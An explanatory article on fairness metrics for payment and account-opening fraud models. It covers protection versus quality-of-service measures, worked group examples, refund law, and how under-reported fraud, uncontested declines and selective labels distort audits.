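# Fairness metrics for fraud models, from equal protection against fraud to equal quality of service

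## How a fraud model works and how its mistakes are counted

A fraud model estimates how likely it is that a payment is fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and payment processors use these models to decide which payments to let through. The models miss some fraud and stop some payments that the account holder actually made. If these mistakes fall more heavily on one group of customers, such as women or people over 60, the model may be unfair to that group. Auditors use fairness metrics to check for this. Protection metrics measure how well the model stops fraud for each group, and service metrics measure how often it inconveniences honest customers in each group.

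UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, distinguishes two kinds of fraud in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Fraud is unauthorised when a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, and authorised when a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Card fraud, the main case here, is overwhelmingly unauthorised and is typically a purchase with stolen card details.

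Few card payments are fraudulent. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counted 17.06 million fraudulent payments among roughly 111 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area. That is 0.015%, or about one payment in 6,500. The share by value was 0.033%, because the average fraudulent card payment was about twice the size of the average card payment. Remote payments, which are mostly online, had a fraud rate of 0.068% by number, compared with 0.003% for payments made in person.

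Fraud is more common per person than per payment, because each person makes many payments. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026), 16% of American adults reported fraud involving their credit card.

Published totals also leave out most of the fraud that the models are meant to catch, because UK Finance counts a case only when somebody has lost money. In 2025 it counted 3.78 million cases on UK-issued cards, worth £594.9 million, or about £158 each. The industry stopped a further £1.33 billion of card fraud before any loss occurred.

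### From payment to decision

Most fraud models learn from past payments. *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, in the online academic textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes the usual method. A bank or processor builds a table with one row per past payment. The columns hold facts about the payment (amount, time, merchant), the account and the customer, often including computed facts such as the customer's average spending. The last column is the label, 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a genuine one. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its output fits the labels well. The finished model takes the facts of a new payment, which has no label yet, and outputs a risk score.

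The model is one of several controls. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a system in which the payment terminal first checks the PIN, the card's status and the available balance. Hand-written rules then block the most obvious fraud. Payments that pass are authorised, and only then scored by the model and further hand-written rules, quickly enough to block the card before a thief can use it again. Human investigators review the highest-scoring payments and call the cardholders.

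Other systems run the model before a payment goes through. Stripe, a large payment processor, describes its own system, Radar, in *Transaction risk prevention*. Radar gives each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows the rest, though a merchant can send elevated-risk payments to a person for review. A merchant can also have Radar request 3DS authentication, in which the customer must prove to the card issuer that they are the cardholder, often with a one-time code.

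The system flags a payment when its score is above a set value, called the threshold. The mathematics doesn't determine this value, so someone has to choose it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* offer merchants a choice between "maximize protection", "balance risk and revenue" and "maximize revenue", and Stripe manages the blocking threshold to match.

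A fraud model scores a payment in under a second, but it takes much longer to find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Investigators can check and label only a few payments each day. Most other fraud is labeled only after the customer notices a strange charge and reports it, which takes days or weeks according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). The payments data in *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) combine two such signals, chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) and fraud reports from banks. Usually nobody confirms that a payment was genuine, so it gets that label by default after a fixed period, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains. A payment that the system declined may never get a label, which is known as the selective labels problem. Real labels are therefore not complete and correct, but the counts below assume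 that they are.

### The four outcomes

The decision and the label place each payment in one of four cells. Statisticians call a payment "positive" if the model flags it as fraud.

| | Model flags the payment | Model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Payment is fraudulent | Fraud caught (true positive, TP) | Fraud missed (false negative, FN) |
| Payment is genuine | Genuine declined (false positive, FP) | Genuine approved (true negative, TN) |

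The table treats a flag as a decline, but real systems can also challenge the customer or block the card. A customer who passes a 3DS challenge loses half a minute, while one whose card the bank has blocked may be stuck at a till with no other way to pay. An auditor has to decide which of these actions count as a flag before counting anything, and must apply the same rule to every group.

### The metrics

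All the standard metrics are ratios of these four counts, or of the value of the payments counted. Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The model flags 8 of those 10, along with 40 genuine payments. The 8 frauds it catches are worth £50 each, and the 2 it misses are worth £800 each.

| Metric | Formula | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate (prevalence, base rate) | (TP + FN) / all payments | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
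| True positive rate (TPR, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Value detection rate (VDR) | money in TP / money in (TP + FN) | £400 / £2,000 = 20% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,950 / 9,952 = 99.98% |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) = 1 − NPV | 2 / 9,952 = 0.02% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 40 / 9,990 = 0.4% |
| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 8 / 48 = 16.7% |
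| False positive ratio (FP ratio) | FP / TP | 40 / 8 = 5 |

TPR is the share of frauds that the model flags, and VDR is the share of the stolen money that it flags. The two can differ widely, as they do here, when the model is good at catching small frauds and bad at large ones. NPV is the share of approved payments that are genuine. It is close to 100% for nearly any model because fraud is rare. Approving all 10,000 payments would give an NPV of 99.9%.

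Because fraud is so rare, plain accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) is also unsuitable. On the European card figures, a program that approved every transaction would be right 99.985% of the time and catch no fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook rejects simple error counts for this reason and says the field has no agreed set of measures to replace them.

FPR and the FP ratio are easy to confuse. FPR divides the number of wrongly flagged payments by the number of genuine payments, so it is the chance that a genuine payment is wrongly flagged, which is 0.4% in the small case. The FP ratio divides the same 40 payments by the number of frauds caught, so it is the number of genuine payments the model stops for each fraud it catches, here 5. Fraud teams like the FP ratio because it shows this tradeoff directly. It carries the same information as precision, which equals 1 / (1 + FP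 ratio).

The link between the two runs through the fraud rate. Write *p* for the fraud rate. Out of *N* payments the model wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N*, and it catches TPR × *p* × *N*. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\text{FP ratio} = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose the small case had 5 frauds instead of 10, with TPR and FPR unchanged. The model would catch 4 and still flag about 40 genuine payments, so the FP ratio would double to 10, even though each genuine payment would have the same chance of being flagged as before. Two groups with different fraud rates can therefore match on FPR and differ on the FP ratio, or the other way round.

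To compare groups, an auditor computes a metric separately for each and takes the difference. This difference is the parity gap. The normalised gap divides it by the larger of the two values:

$$\text{normalised gap} = \frac{|M_A - M_B|}{\max(M_A, M_B)},$$

where *M* is the metric and A and B are the groups. If one group has an FPR of 0.2% and another 0.4%, the parity gap is 0.2 percentage points, which looks like nothing. The normalised gap is 50%, because honest customers in the second group run into trouble twice as often. Both versions are usually given as absolute values. That is convenient for charts, but it conceals which group comes off worse, so the group values belong beside any gap.

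### Two groups for a worked example

The following figures are invented. One model with one threshold screened the payments of two groups of customers and declined every payment it flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Fraudulent transactions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Fraud caught (TP) | 600 | 240 |
| Fraud missed (FN) | 400 | 160 |
| Genuine transactions | 999,000 | 199,600 |
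| Genuine declined (FP) | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Genuine approved (TN) | 996,000 | 198,400 |

Fraud rates in both groups are higher than the European figures for online card payments. The higher rates keep the numbers round, and they are plausible because the table includes fraud the model stopped.

### Sorting the metrics by what they protect

In September 2024 researchers at Featurespace, a fraud-detection software company, and at the universities of Cambridge and Warwick proposed sorting these measures into four groups (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*). They then used the groups to audit models trained on synthetic card data.

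| Group | Metrics compared between customer groups |
|---|---|
| Protection against fraud | TPR, VDR, NPV |
| Quality of service | Precision, FPR |
| Both at once | F1 score, equalized odds, demographic parity, ROC AUC, PR AUC |
| Protection at a fixed quality of service | TPR or VDR at a set FP ratio |

The mixed metrics need some explaining, and in fraud most of them need some suspicion too.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, or 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR). In the small case, precision is 16.7% and TPR is 80%, so the F1 score is about 0.28. A group with 80% precision and 16.7% TPR would have the same F1 score, but the model would miss five in six of the frauds against it instead of one in five. Groups with equal F1 scores can therefore have very unequal protection against fraud.

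Equalized odds, as Kamalaruban and colleagues compute it, is the gap in TPR plus the gap in FPR. This sum hides large relative differences between small FPRs. If the FPR is 0.4% in one group and 0.2% in the other, one rate is twice the other, but the gap adds only 0.002 to the sum. A gap of five percentage points in TPR adds 0.05.

Demographic parity compares the share of payments that the model flags in each group, regardless of whether the flags were right. In the small case that share is 48 in 10,000, and 40 of the 48 are mistakes. If one group suffers more fraud than another, a model that works equally well for both will flag a larger share of the first group's payments, and demographic parity will show a gap.

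The two AUC (area under the curve) measures don't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The PR curve plots precision against TPR in the same way. The Fraud Detection Handbook and Kamalaruban and colleagues both consider ROC AUC a poor fit for fraud, and the small case shows why. Another 40 false alarms would raise FPR only from 0.4% to 0.8%, a tiny step along the ROC curve, but would cut precision from 16.7% to 9.1%, a drop that PR AUC reflects.

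The last group of metrics addresses a weakness in comparing TPR alone. A model can reach a higher TPR in one group simply by flagging more of that group's payments, which also means more declined purchases for its members. To correct for this, the auditor finds the threshold for each customer group at which the FP ratio equals a set number, such as 5, and compares TPR or VDR at those thresholds. This shows how well each group is protected when the number of false positives per fraud caught is the same. However, a system in use may apply one threshold to everybody, in which case the comparison doesn't describe that system. An equal FP ratio is also only one kind of equal quality of service, since under the formula above, FPR can still differ between groups whenever their fraud rates do.

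The split between protection and service matters more here than in most of the fields where researchers developed these metrics. In lending or hiring, one prediction is clearly favourable because applicants want the loan or the job. A group that gets more approvals therefore seems better treated, although a loan doesn't benefit a borrower who cannot repay it. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that a fraud model has no such favourable prediction. A flag is a nuisance or worse to a customer who is trying to buy groceries, but it protects one whose card details have been stolen. Approval helps the first customer and harms the second, and the same person may be in both situations within a week.

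The number of flags alone therefore doesn't show how well a model serves each group. If a model flags twice as many payments in one group as in another, the first group may be better protected from fraud, have more legitimate payments flagged, or both. The term "equal opportunity" can also mislead. Researchers use it to mean equal TPR across groups, which makes sense when a positive prediction means a job offer. In fraud detection, a positive prediction means a declined card, and the "opportunity" is the chance to have a theft stopped.

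## Choosing metrics by who is harmed by each mistake

A missed fraud and a false alarm often harm different people, so an auditor has to work out who each mistake harms before choosing a metric. The answer differs between card fraud, account-opening fraud and benefit fraud, and a high true positive rate (TPR) can be good for a group in one of these settings and bad for it in another.

### Three fraud settings

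In card fraud, both mistakes harm the cardholder, although a refund may later make up for a missed theft. The thief isn't in the customer data, so the group recorded for a stolen-card payment is the victim's. The TPR for women is therefore the share of thefts against women that the model catches, and a low value means women get less protection.

In account-opening fraud, a criminal applies for a bank account under a stolen or invented identity, spends the credit that comes with it and disappears. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe this fraud in *Turning the Tables*. The paper introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which are synthetic data modelled on real applications to one bank. According to the paper, the bank bears the whole loss because it can't trace the fraudster. A person whose identity was stolen may also have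 to deal with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. A false alarm denies an honest applicant an account.

The group label is also less reliable here, because the fraudster fills in the form. In the bank's original data, the fraud rate was about 2% for applicants over 50 and 1% for younger ones. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks offer older customers more credit. If so, the TPR for over-50s is the share of fake over-50s that the model catches. Catching one benefits a real person over 50 only if the fraudster stole that person's identity rather than inventing one.

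In benefit fraud, the claimant is the suspect, and the public pays when fraud goes undetected. Amsterdam tested a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and shelved it in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators could ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home, so a false alarm could put an honest claimant through all of this.

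The results for the city's first model show how the meaning of TPR changes. The shares that Lighthouse Reports published imply that the model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, and about 44% of the Dutch ones. In card fraud, such a gap would mean that non-Dutch customers were better protected, but here it means that non-Dutch applicants with something wrong in their application were more likely to be investigated. One can still argue for equal enforcement, meaning that people who break the same rule should run the same risk, but closing the gap by catching more Dutch applicants would not help non-Dutch ones.

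| | Card fraud | Account-opening fraud | Benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a missed fraud | The cardholder, or whoever refunds them | The bank and any person impersonated | The public |
| Who bears a false alarm | The cardholder | An honest applicant | An honest claimant |
| What a higher TPR means for a group | The model stops more thefts from its members | The model stops more fake applications that claim to come from it | The model catches more of its members |

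A bank therefore owes the members of each group equal TPR only where they are the victims, as in card fraud. People whose identities are stolen to open accounts are a partial exception, but they are often not the bank's customers, and TPR counts fraud in their names together with fraud in the names of invented people.

### Punitive and assistive decisions

A rule of thumb for choosing between the two families of metrics comes from the "fairness tree", a flowchart that leads from the decision to the metric. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues designed it with policymakers after early users of *Aequitas* (2018), their open-source toolkit for fairness audits, complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which to use.

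The choice of metric depends mainly on whether the decision helps or hurts the people it singles out. A housing inspection that can end in a fine is punitive, so the auditor compares false positives across groups, using the false positive rate (FPR) or the share of flags that are wrong. Help with housing costs is assistive, so the auditor compares false negatives, using the false omission rate or the false negative rate. Because the false negative rate is 1 − the true positive rate (TPR), equal false negative rates are equivalent to TPR parity.

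This works well enough for account opening and benefits, where a flag leads to a refusal or an investigation. Both outcomes are punitive, so the auditor should compare false positive rates.

Choosing a metric by whether an intervention is punitive or assistive doesn't work for card fraud. Declining a payment is punitive if the cardholder is making it and assistive if a thief is, and the bank doesn't know which when it declines. Treating a decline as assistive also means assuming that false positives are harmless. In one case study by Saleiro and colleagues, a city planned to offer preventive help to the 150 people at highest risk of reoffending, and the researchers set false positives aside because unneeded help wouldn't hurt anybody. An unneeded decline does hurt the cardholder, so card fraud calls for measuring both false positives and false negatives. The researchers looked at both in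 another case, a police department's model that picked out officers for extra training or counselling.

The right metric also depends on what the bank does with a flag. A text message asking the customer to confirm a purchase takes a few seconds and is almost entirely helpful. Freezing the account is much closer to a punishment. A bank that uses one model for both should audit the two actions separately.

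### The case for putting service first

Jesus and colleagues measure fairness only by comparing false positive rates (FPRs), because a false positive denies an honest person banking, which they call a basic right in the European Union. They add that repeatedly refusing credit to one group can widen gaps in wealth. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compares both FPRs and false negative rates for real applications to a large European bank. It includes FPRs for a similar reason, which is that equal FPRs ensure the bank doesn't disproportionately deny any group access to banking.

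The bank's incentives strengthen this argument. The bank pays for missed fraud, so it will try to catch it whether or not an auditor asks. It has less reason to care which honest applicants it turns away. Both Feedzai papers cap the overall FPR at 5%, because wrongly flagged customers may leave. But the overall FPR can be 5% even if it is 3% in one group and 13% in another a quarter the size.

An auditor who looks only at protection against fraud could miss problems like Citibank's treatment of applicants with Armenian surnames. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, described this treatment in its *Consent Order* (2023). Between 2015 and 2021, employees who manually reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards gave extra scrutiny to people whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially around Glendale, California. The employees suspected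 these applicants of planning to run up charges and leave the country, and often rejected them. Supervisors and trainers told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded lines. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

No model was involved, but a model could produce the same result. If a bank declines more applications from a group and changes nothing else, the group's TPR can only rise or stay the same. An auditor who looked only at TPR might have concluded that Citibank was unusually good at stopping fraud among Armenian Americans. The bureau instead compared denial rates for similar applicants, which doesn't require knowing who would have committed fraud.

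The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) lifted the order on 16 October 2025, after Citibank had paid a $24.5 million penalty and compensated applicants. The bureau also waived any alleged noncompliance. Banking Dive reported that the order ended three years early and that the bureau's head, Russell Vought, blamed "rogue conduct by a few underwriters". His explanation is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier finding that supervisors and trainers took part.

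Prioritizing equal quality of service still leaves a choice of metric. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared wrongly flagged applicants as a share of *all* applicants in each group. Its first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.3. The FPRs were 43.9% and 25.9%, a ratio of 1.7. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. If the concern is how honest people fare, FPR is the better measure because its denominator includes only them.

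Some philosophers, including Long (2020) in *Fairness in machine learning*, argue against treating FPR parity as a measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that a group's FPR depends on who is in the group. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose estimated chance of being a fraudster is above 10%, and its estimates are equally accurate for everyone. A group may still have a higher FPR if many of its honest members have just moved and so have little address history. The bank has treated equal risks equally, so the gap is weak evidence that the model is biased. But honest people in that group are still refused accounts more often, and the bank may want to reduce the gap for that reason.

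### The case for putting protection first

The argument for service first is weaker when customers pay for missed fraud themselves. Suppose a criminal poses as a bank's security team and persuades a retired customer to transfer £20,000 of savings. A false alarm on a genuine transfer usually means a phone call and a delay, while a miss could lose the customer money they will never earn back. Only a great many unnecessary phone calls would outweigh that loss, so the auditor should first check whether the model protects each group equally. The value detection rate (VDR) matters as well as TPR, because the harm depends heavily on the amount stolen.

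Slow refunds can also justify putting protection first. Debit card fraud takes money from the customer's own account, and rent may be due before the bank refunds the money, whereas credit card fraud spends the bank's money and the customer disputes the bill. A group that relies on debit cards can therefore be worse off than other groups with the same TPR.

Refund law largely decides who pays for fraud. For unauthorised payments, British banks must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day, and can usually leave them with no more than £35 of the loss. US federal law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50. For debit cards, the limit can rise to $500 if the customer is slow to report a lost card, and customers who ignore their statements for more than 60 days can lose more.

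The rules differ more for authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the customer into paying. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such fraud on domestic bank transfers, up to a limit, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the United States, the federal rule on electronic transfers covers only unauthorised ones, so a customer tricked into sending money usually has no right to a refund under it.

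Refunds can change which mistake harms customers more. In the invented Group A above, the model missed 400 frauds and declined 3,000 genuine payments. Suppose that each missed fraud costs the customer £150 and each wrongful decline causes £5 worth of trouble. Without refunds, customers lose £60,000 from missed fraud and £15,000 from declines, so missed fraud makes up 80% of the harm. If the bank refunds every fraud and each victim loses only £15 worth of time, the harm from missed fraud falls to £6,000, or 29% of the total.

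The bank now bears the other £60,000, which gives it a reason to lower its threshold and decline more payments. Refunds therefore make service metrics more important, because missed fraud hurts customers less and the bank has more reason to risk false alarms.

Refunds reduce the harm of missed fraud only for customers who get them. To get one, a customer has to notice the fraud, report it and sometimes convince the bank that they weren't careless. If customers in one group are less likely to get refunds, a gap in fraud protection still costs them money. An auditor should compare refund rates between groups before giving equal protection less weight because of refunds.

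### When either mistake falls on the customer

For most card fraud, it is best to use both families of metrics. Even a customer who gets a full refund has to deal with the theft, and false alarms harm the same customer. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend assessing both harms before choosing metrics, and suggest that the two may deserve different weights. The weights should reflect the consequences for customers, which may differ from the bank's own losses.

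An auditor who uses both families of metrics can't expect all of them to be equal. In the invented example, the model has the same TPR (60%) and precision (16.7%) in both groups, but it fails a test of equal FPR, because its FPR is 0.3% in Group A and 0.6% in Group B. By the formula for the FP ratio, if two groups have the same TPR and precision, their FPRs must be in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraud rate. Group B's fraud rate is twice Group A's, so its FPR is about twice as high. A model can equalise TPR, FPR and precision between groups with different fraud rates only if it catches no fraud or raises no false alarms. The auditor has to decide in advance which of these metrics matter most, or it will be tempting to pick whichever ones look best.

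Mistakes counted by the same metric can also differ in harm. FPR counts a declined grocery payment and a declined luxury purchase equally, but Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that declining a payment for essentials can have immediate and critical consequences. Two groups could have the same FPR while one has most of its false alarms at supermarkets and pharmacies and the other at jewellers. Calculating FPR separately for essential purchases would reveal this difference. VDR has a similar weakness because it counts one missed fraud of £5,000 as much as 50 of £100, even if the £5,000 came from a wealthy customer and each £100 was somebody's food budget.

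### What the law asks for

The law gives little help in choosing between these metrics. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits can still be high-risk. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they can justify it. US law calls a similar idea disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a federal rule effective from 21 July 2026 removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Intentional discrimination, which the bureau found at Citibank, remains illegal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association are challenging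 the change in court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). States can also set their own rules, and *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that mortgage lenders are fighting one of them. Under the definition quoted in the Citibank order, refusing a card purchase at the point of sale is generally not an "adverse action", so the bank generally doesn't owe the cardholder the statement of reasons that a rejected applicant would get.

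## Assembling fraud labels and customer groups

To compute any of these metrics, an auditor needs to know whether each payment was fraudulent and which group the customer belongs to. Banks and payment processors have incomplete records of fraud and often no record of customers' groups. Gaps in either kind of data can hide unfair treatment or make fair treatment look unfair.

### Fraud that nobody reports

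A missed fraud that nobody reports usually keeps its default label, "genuine". In the invented example, suppose customers in Group A report every missed fraud, and customers in Group B report only 70%. The bank then learns of 112 of the 160 frauds that the model missed in Group B and records the other 48 as genuine payments. It calculates a true positive rate (TPR) of 240 / 352, or 68%, for Group B, when the real figure is 60%. Group B looks better protected than Group A because its customers report a smaller share of missed frauds.

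More generally, if customers report a share *r* of the fraud that the model misses,

$$\text{measured TPR} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + r\,(1-\text{TPR})}.$$

Under-reporting can also hide a real gap. If the true TPR in Group B were 51%, the bank would measure it as 60%, the same as in Group A. Negative predictive value (NPV) comes out too high for the same reason. The false positive rate (FPR) hardly changes, because 48 extra payments make little difference among 200,000. The value detection rate (VDR) may be distorted less than TPR, since customers are more likely to notice a missing £800 than a missing £8.

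Treating everyone without a fraud label as honest can lead to serious errors. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company records, includes a delivery firm whose couriers sometimes steal orders. Because the data are simulated, the researchers know who the thieves are. Of the 203 couriers that the firm's risk system warned and then deactivated, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 that it warned and never deactivated. An analyst who used deactivation as the fraud label would count more than half of the thieves as honest.

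There is good evidence that reporting differs between communities, though it comes from complaints to consumer agencies rather than card disputes. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) used nine legal cases for which the US Federal Trade Commission had lists of the affected customers, and compared the people each company had harmed with the people who complained about it. After adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics of each zip code, Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of black residents in a zip code goes from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents.

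The gap persisted in cases where victims lost more than $2,000 on average, which few people would fail to notice, so overlooked small losses probably aren't the main cause. In those cases, complaints per victim fell by 80% with the share of black residents and 47% with the share of Hispanic residents. Not knowing where to complain could explain part of the gap, but Raval tentatively attributes it to lower trust in society generally. Distrust of government doesn't seem to explain it, because complaints to the non-governmental Better Business Bureaus show a similar pattern.

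Raw complaint counts don't reveal this problem. In a companion paper, Raval found more complaints per head in heavily black areas than elsewhere. Those areas had so many more victims per head that their complaint rate was higher despite fewer complaints per victim.

The gap is probably smaller for card disputes, because a customer who disputes a payment can expect to get the money back. Disputes are also far more common than complaints to agencies. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* found that only 4.8% of victims had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency, while *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) found that 67% of American identity-theft victims had contacted a credit card company or bank. But customers can only dispute payments they notice, and the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Fraud and computer misuse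 in England and Wales* (2026) reported that only 72% of people said they regularly checked the transactions on their bank statements.

Banks also discover some missed fraud themselves. Harrell and Thompson found that, among victims whose existing accounts had been misused, 27% learned of it when a financial institution contacted them and 21% by noticing the charges. A bank that monitors one group's accounts less carefully will therefore collect fewer fraud labels from that group, which will make the group look better protected than it is.

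Customers are also more likely to report fraud when reporting is easier. Grosz and Raval (2025), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, found that a redesign of the FTC's fraud-reporting website raised completed online complaints by 28%. If a bank improved its dispute form and got the same increase in reports from Group B, the measured TPR would fall from 68% to 63% even though the model had not changed. An auditor comparing two years should check whether the reporting process changed between them.

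The best remedy is to estimate each group's reporting rate and correct for it. The auditor can estimate the rate by picking customers at random and going through a year of statements with each, which covers many payments per customer. Checking individual approved payments at random is impractical, because only about one in 4,000 of Group B's approved payments is an unreported fraud. If the statement reviews show that Group B reports 70% of missed fraud, the auditor divides its 112 reported misses by 0.7 to recover the true 160. Raval proposes a similar correction that gives complaints from majority-black areas about twice the weight of those from the median zip code.

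Late reports cause the same distortion as missing ones. If members of one group check their statements less often, an audit run too soon will miss more of the fraud against them. The auditor should therefore use payments old enough that nearly all disputes from every group have arrived.

### Declines that nobody contests

A declined payment is harder to label than an approved one. If the customer answers a text message or calls the bank, the bank may learn that the payment was genuine. But many customers use another card instead, and Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* notes that a customer declined at checkout often doesn't try again. In a white paper from Sift, a fraud-prevention company, one practitioner warns that counting the customers who call or retry always understates the number of false positives.

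Suppose the bank labels a declined payment as fraud unless the customer contests it, and 20% of the wrongly declined payments in Group B go uncontested. The bank then records 240 genuine payments as frauds that the model caught. The table compares this error with under-reporting and with leaving declined payments out of the data.

| Group B's data | TPR | FPR | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
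| Complete and correct | 60% | 0.60% | 16.7% | 0.081% |
| 30% of missed fraud unreported | 68% | 0.60% | 16.7% | 0.056% |
| 20% of wrong declines uncontested | 75% | 0.48% | 33.3% | 0.081% |
| Declined payments left out | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0.081% |

Uncontested declines make the model look better on both protection and service. Precision doubles because 480 declines count as caught fraud instead of 240. If Group A contests all its wrong declines, Group B will appear to have better fraud protection and more accurate flags only because its members are less likely to contest theirs.

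Leaving out declined payments removes every payment the model flagged, so TPR and FPR are zero for every group, and the parity gaps are zero too. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove the equivalent result for lending and hiring, that the gap in true positive rates among accepted applicants is always zero, however unfair the decisions are.

Without further assumptions, the data give only a range of possible answers, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains for selective labels in general. Group B's TPR would be 0% if none of its 1,440 declined payments were fraudulent and 90% if all of them were. The range for Group A is the same. FPR could be from 0% to 0.72% in Group B and from 0% to 0.36% in Group A. An auditor who knows nothing about the declined payments therefore can't tell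 which group the model serves worse.

Some datasets largely avoid this problem. According to Jesus and colleagues, the bank behind the Bank Account Fraud data rejected applicants only for regulatory reasons or for failing basic eligibility rules, such as being under 18. It therefore learned the outcome for nearly everyone else. A bank that already uses a fraud model to reject applicants doesn't learn whether those applicants would have committed fraud.

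### Releasing a random sample

The most reliable way to find out what would have happened to declined payments is to approve a few of them at random. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud system, explains how to do it:

1. The bank or processor scores each payment and records what it would normally do.
2. It lets through each payment it would have declined with a set probability, such as 2%, and records that probability.
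3. It waits for disputes to arrive. Stripe allowed 60 days.
4. It gives each released payment a weight of 1 divided by the release probability. At 2%, the weight is 50, because each released payment stands for 50 would-be declines. Payments that it would have approved anyway have a weight of 1.
5. It calculates the metrics from the weighted counts, treating released payments as flagged.

In Manapat's example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the threshold. Stripe releases 5% of them, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments are fraudulent. With a weight of 20, these represent 80,000 frauds that the model would have caught. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so the estimated TPR is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

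An audit of a small group has far fewer payments to work with. Releasing 2% of Group B's 1,440 declines gives about 29 cases, of which about 5 will be fraudulent. The 95% margin of error on precision is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.167 \times 0.833}{29}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points either way. The next table shows how this uncertainty carries over to the other metrics, assuming customers report all missed fraud.

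| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be declines | 3,600 | 1,440 |
| Released at 2% | 72 | 29 |
| Range for precision | 8% to 25% | 3% to 30% |
| Range for TPR | 42% to 69% | 22% to 73% |
| Range for FPR | 0.27% to 0.33% | 0.50% to 0.70% |

A small release is therefore enough to show that honest customers in Group B face more declines, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the two groups get equal protection. Most declined payments are genuine, so misjudging a few barely changes the count of false positives, but it can double or halve the estimated number of frauds caught.

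To reduce the margin for Group B to 5 points, the bank would have to release about 213 of the group's declined payments, or 15%. About 36 of these would be fraudulent, costing £5,300 at £150 each, compared with about £700 for the 2% release. The bank could instead release 2% for seven or eight times as long. Raising the release rate only for the smaller group would be quicker, but it would expose that group to more fraud for the sake of a fairness audit. Whichever it chooses, the bank should refund the victims automatically, since it knowingly let the payments through.

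Random release shifts the error caused by under-reporting from TPR to precision and FPR. If customers in Group B report 70% of both released and missed fraud, the two errors cancel out in TPR, which returns to 60%. But the unreported released frauds are counted as false alarms, so measured precision falls to 11.7% and FPR rises to 0.64%. With only 29 cases, the bank can avoid this by asking each customer whether they made the payment.

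A fixed release probability also loses money by letting obvious fraud through. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. At Stripe, the estimates jumped when a single payment like this entered or left the 90-day window. Estimates for small customer groups are especially vulnerable, because one such payment could outweigh all the others in the group. Manapat also warns that repeated attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the processor should release or block a whole checkout session together.

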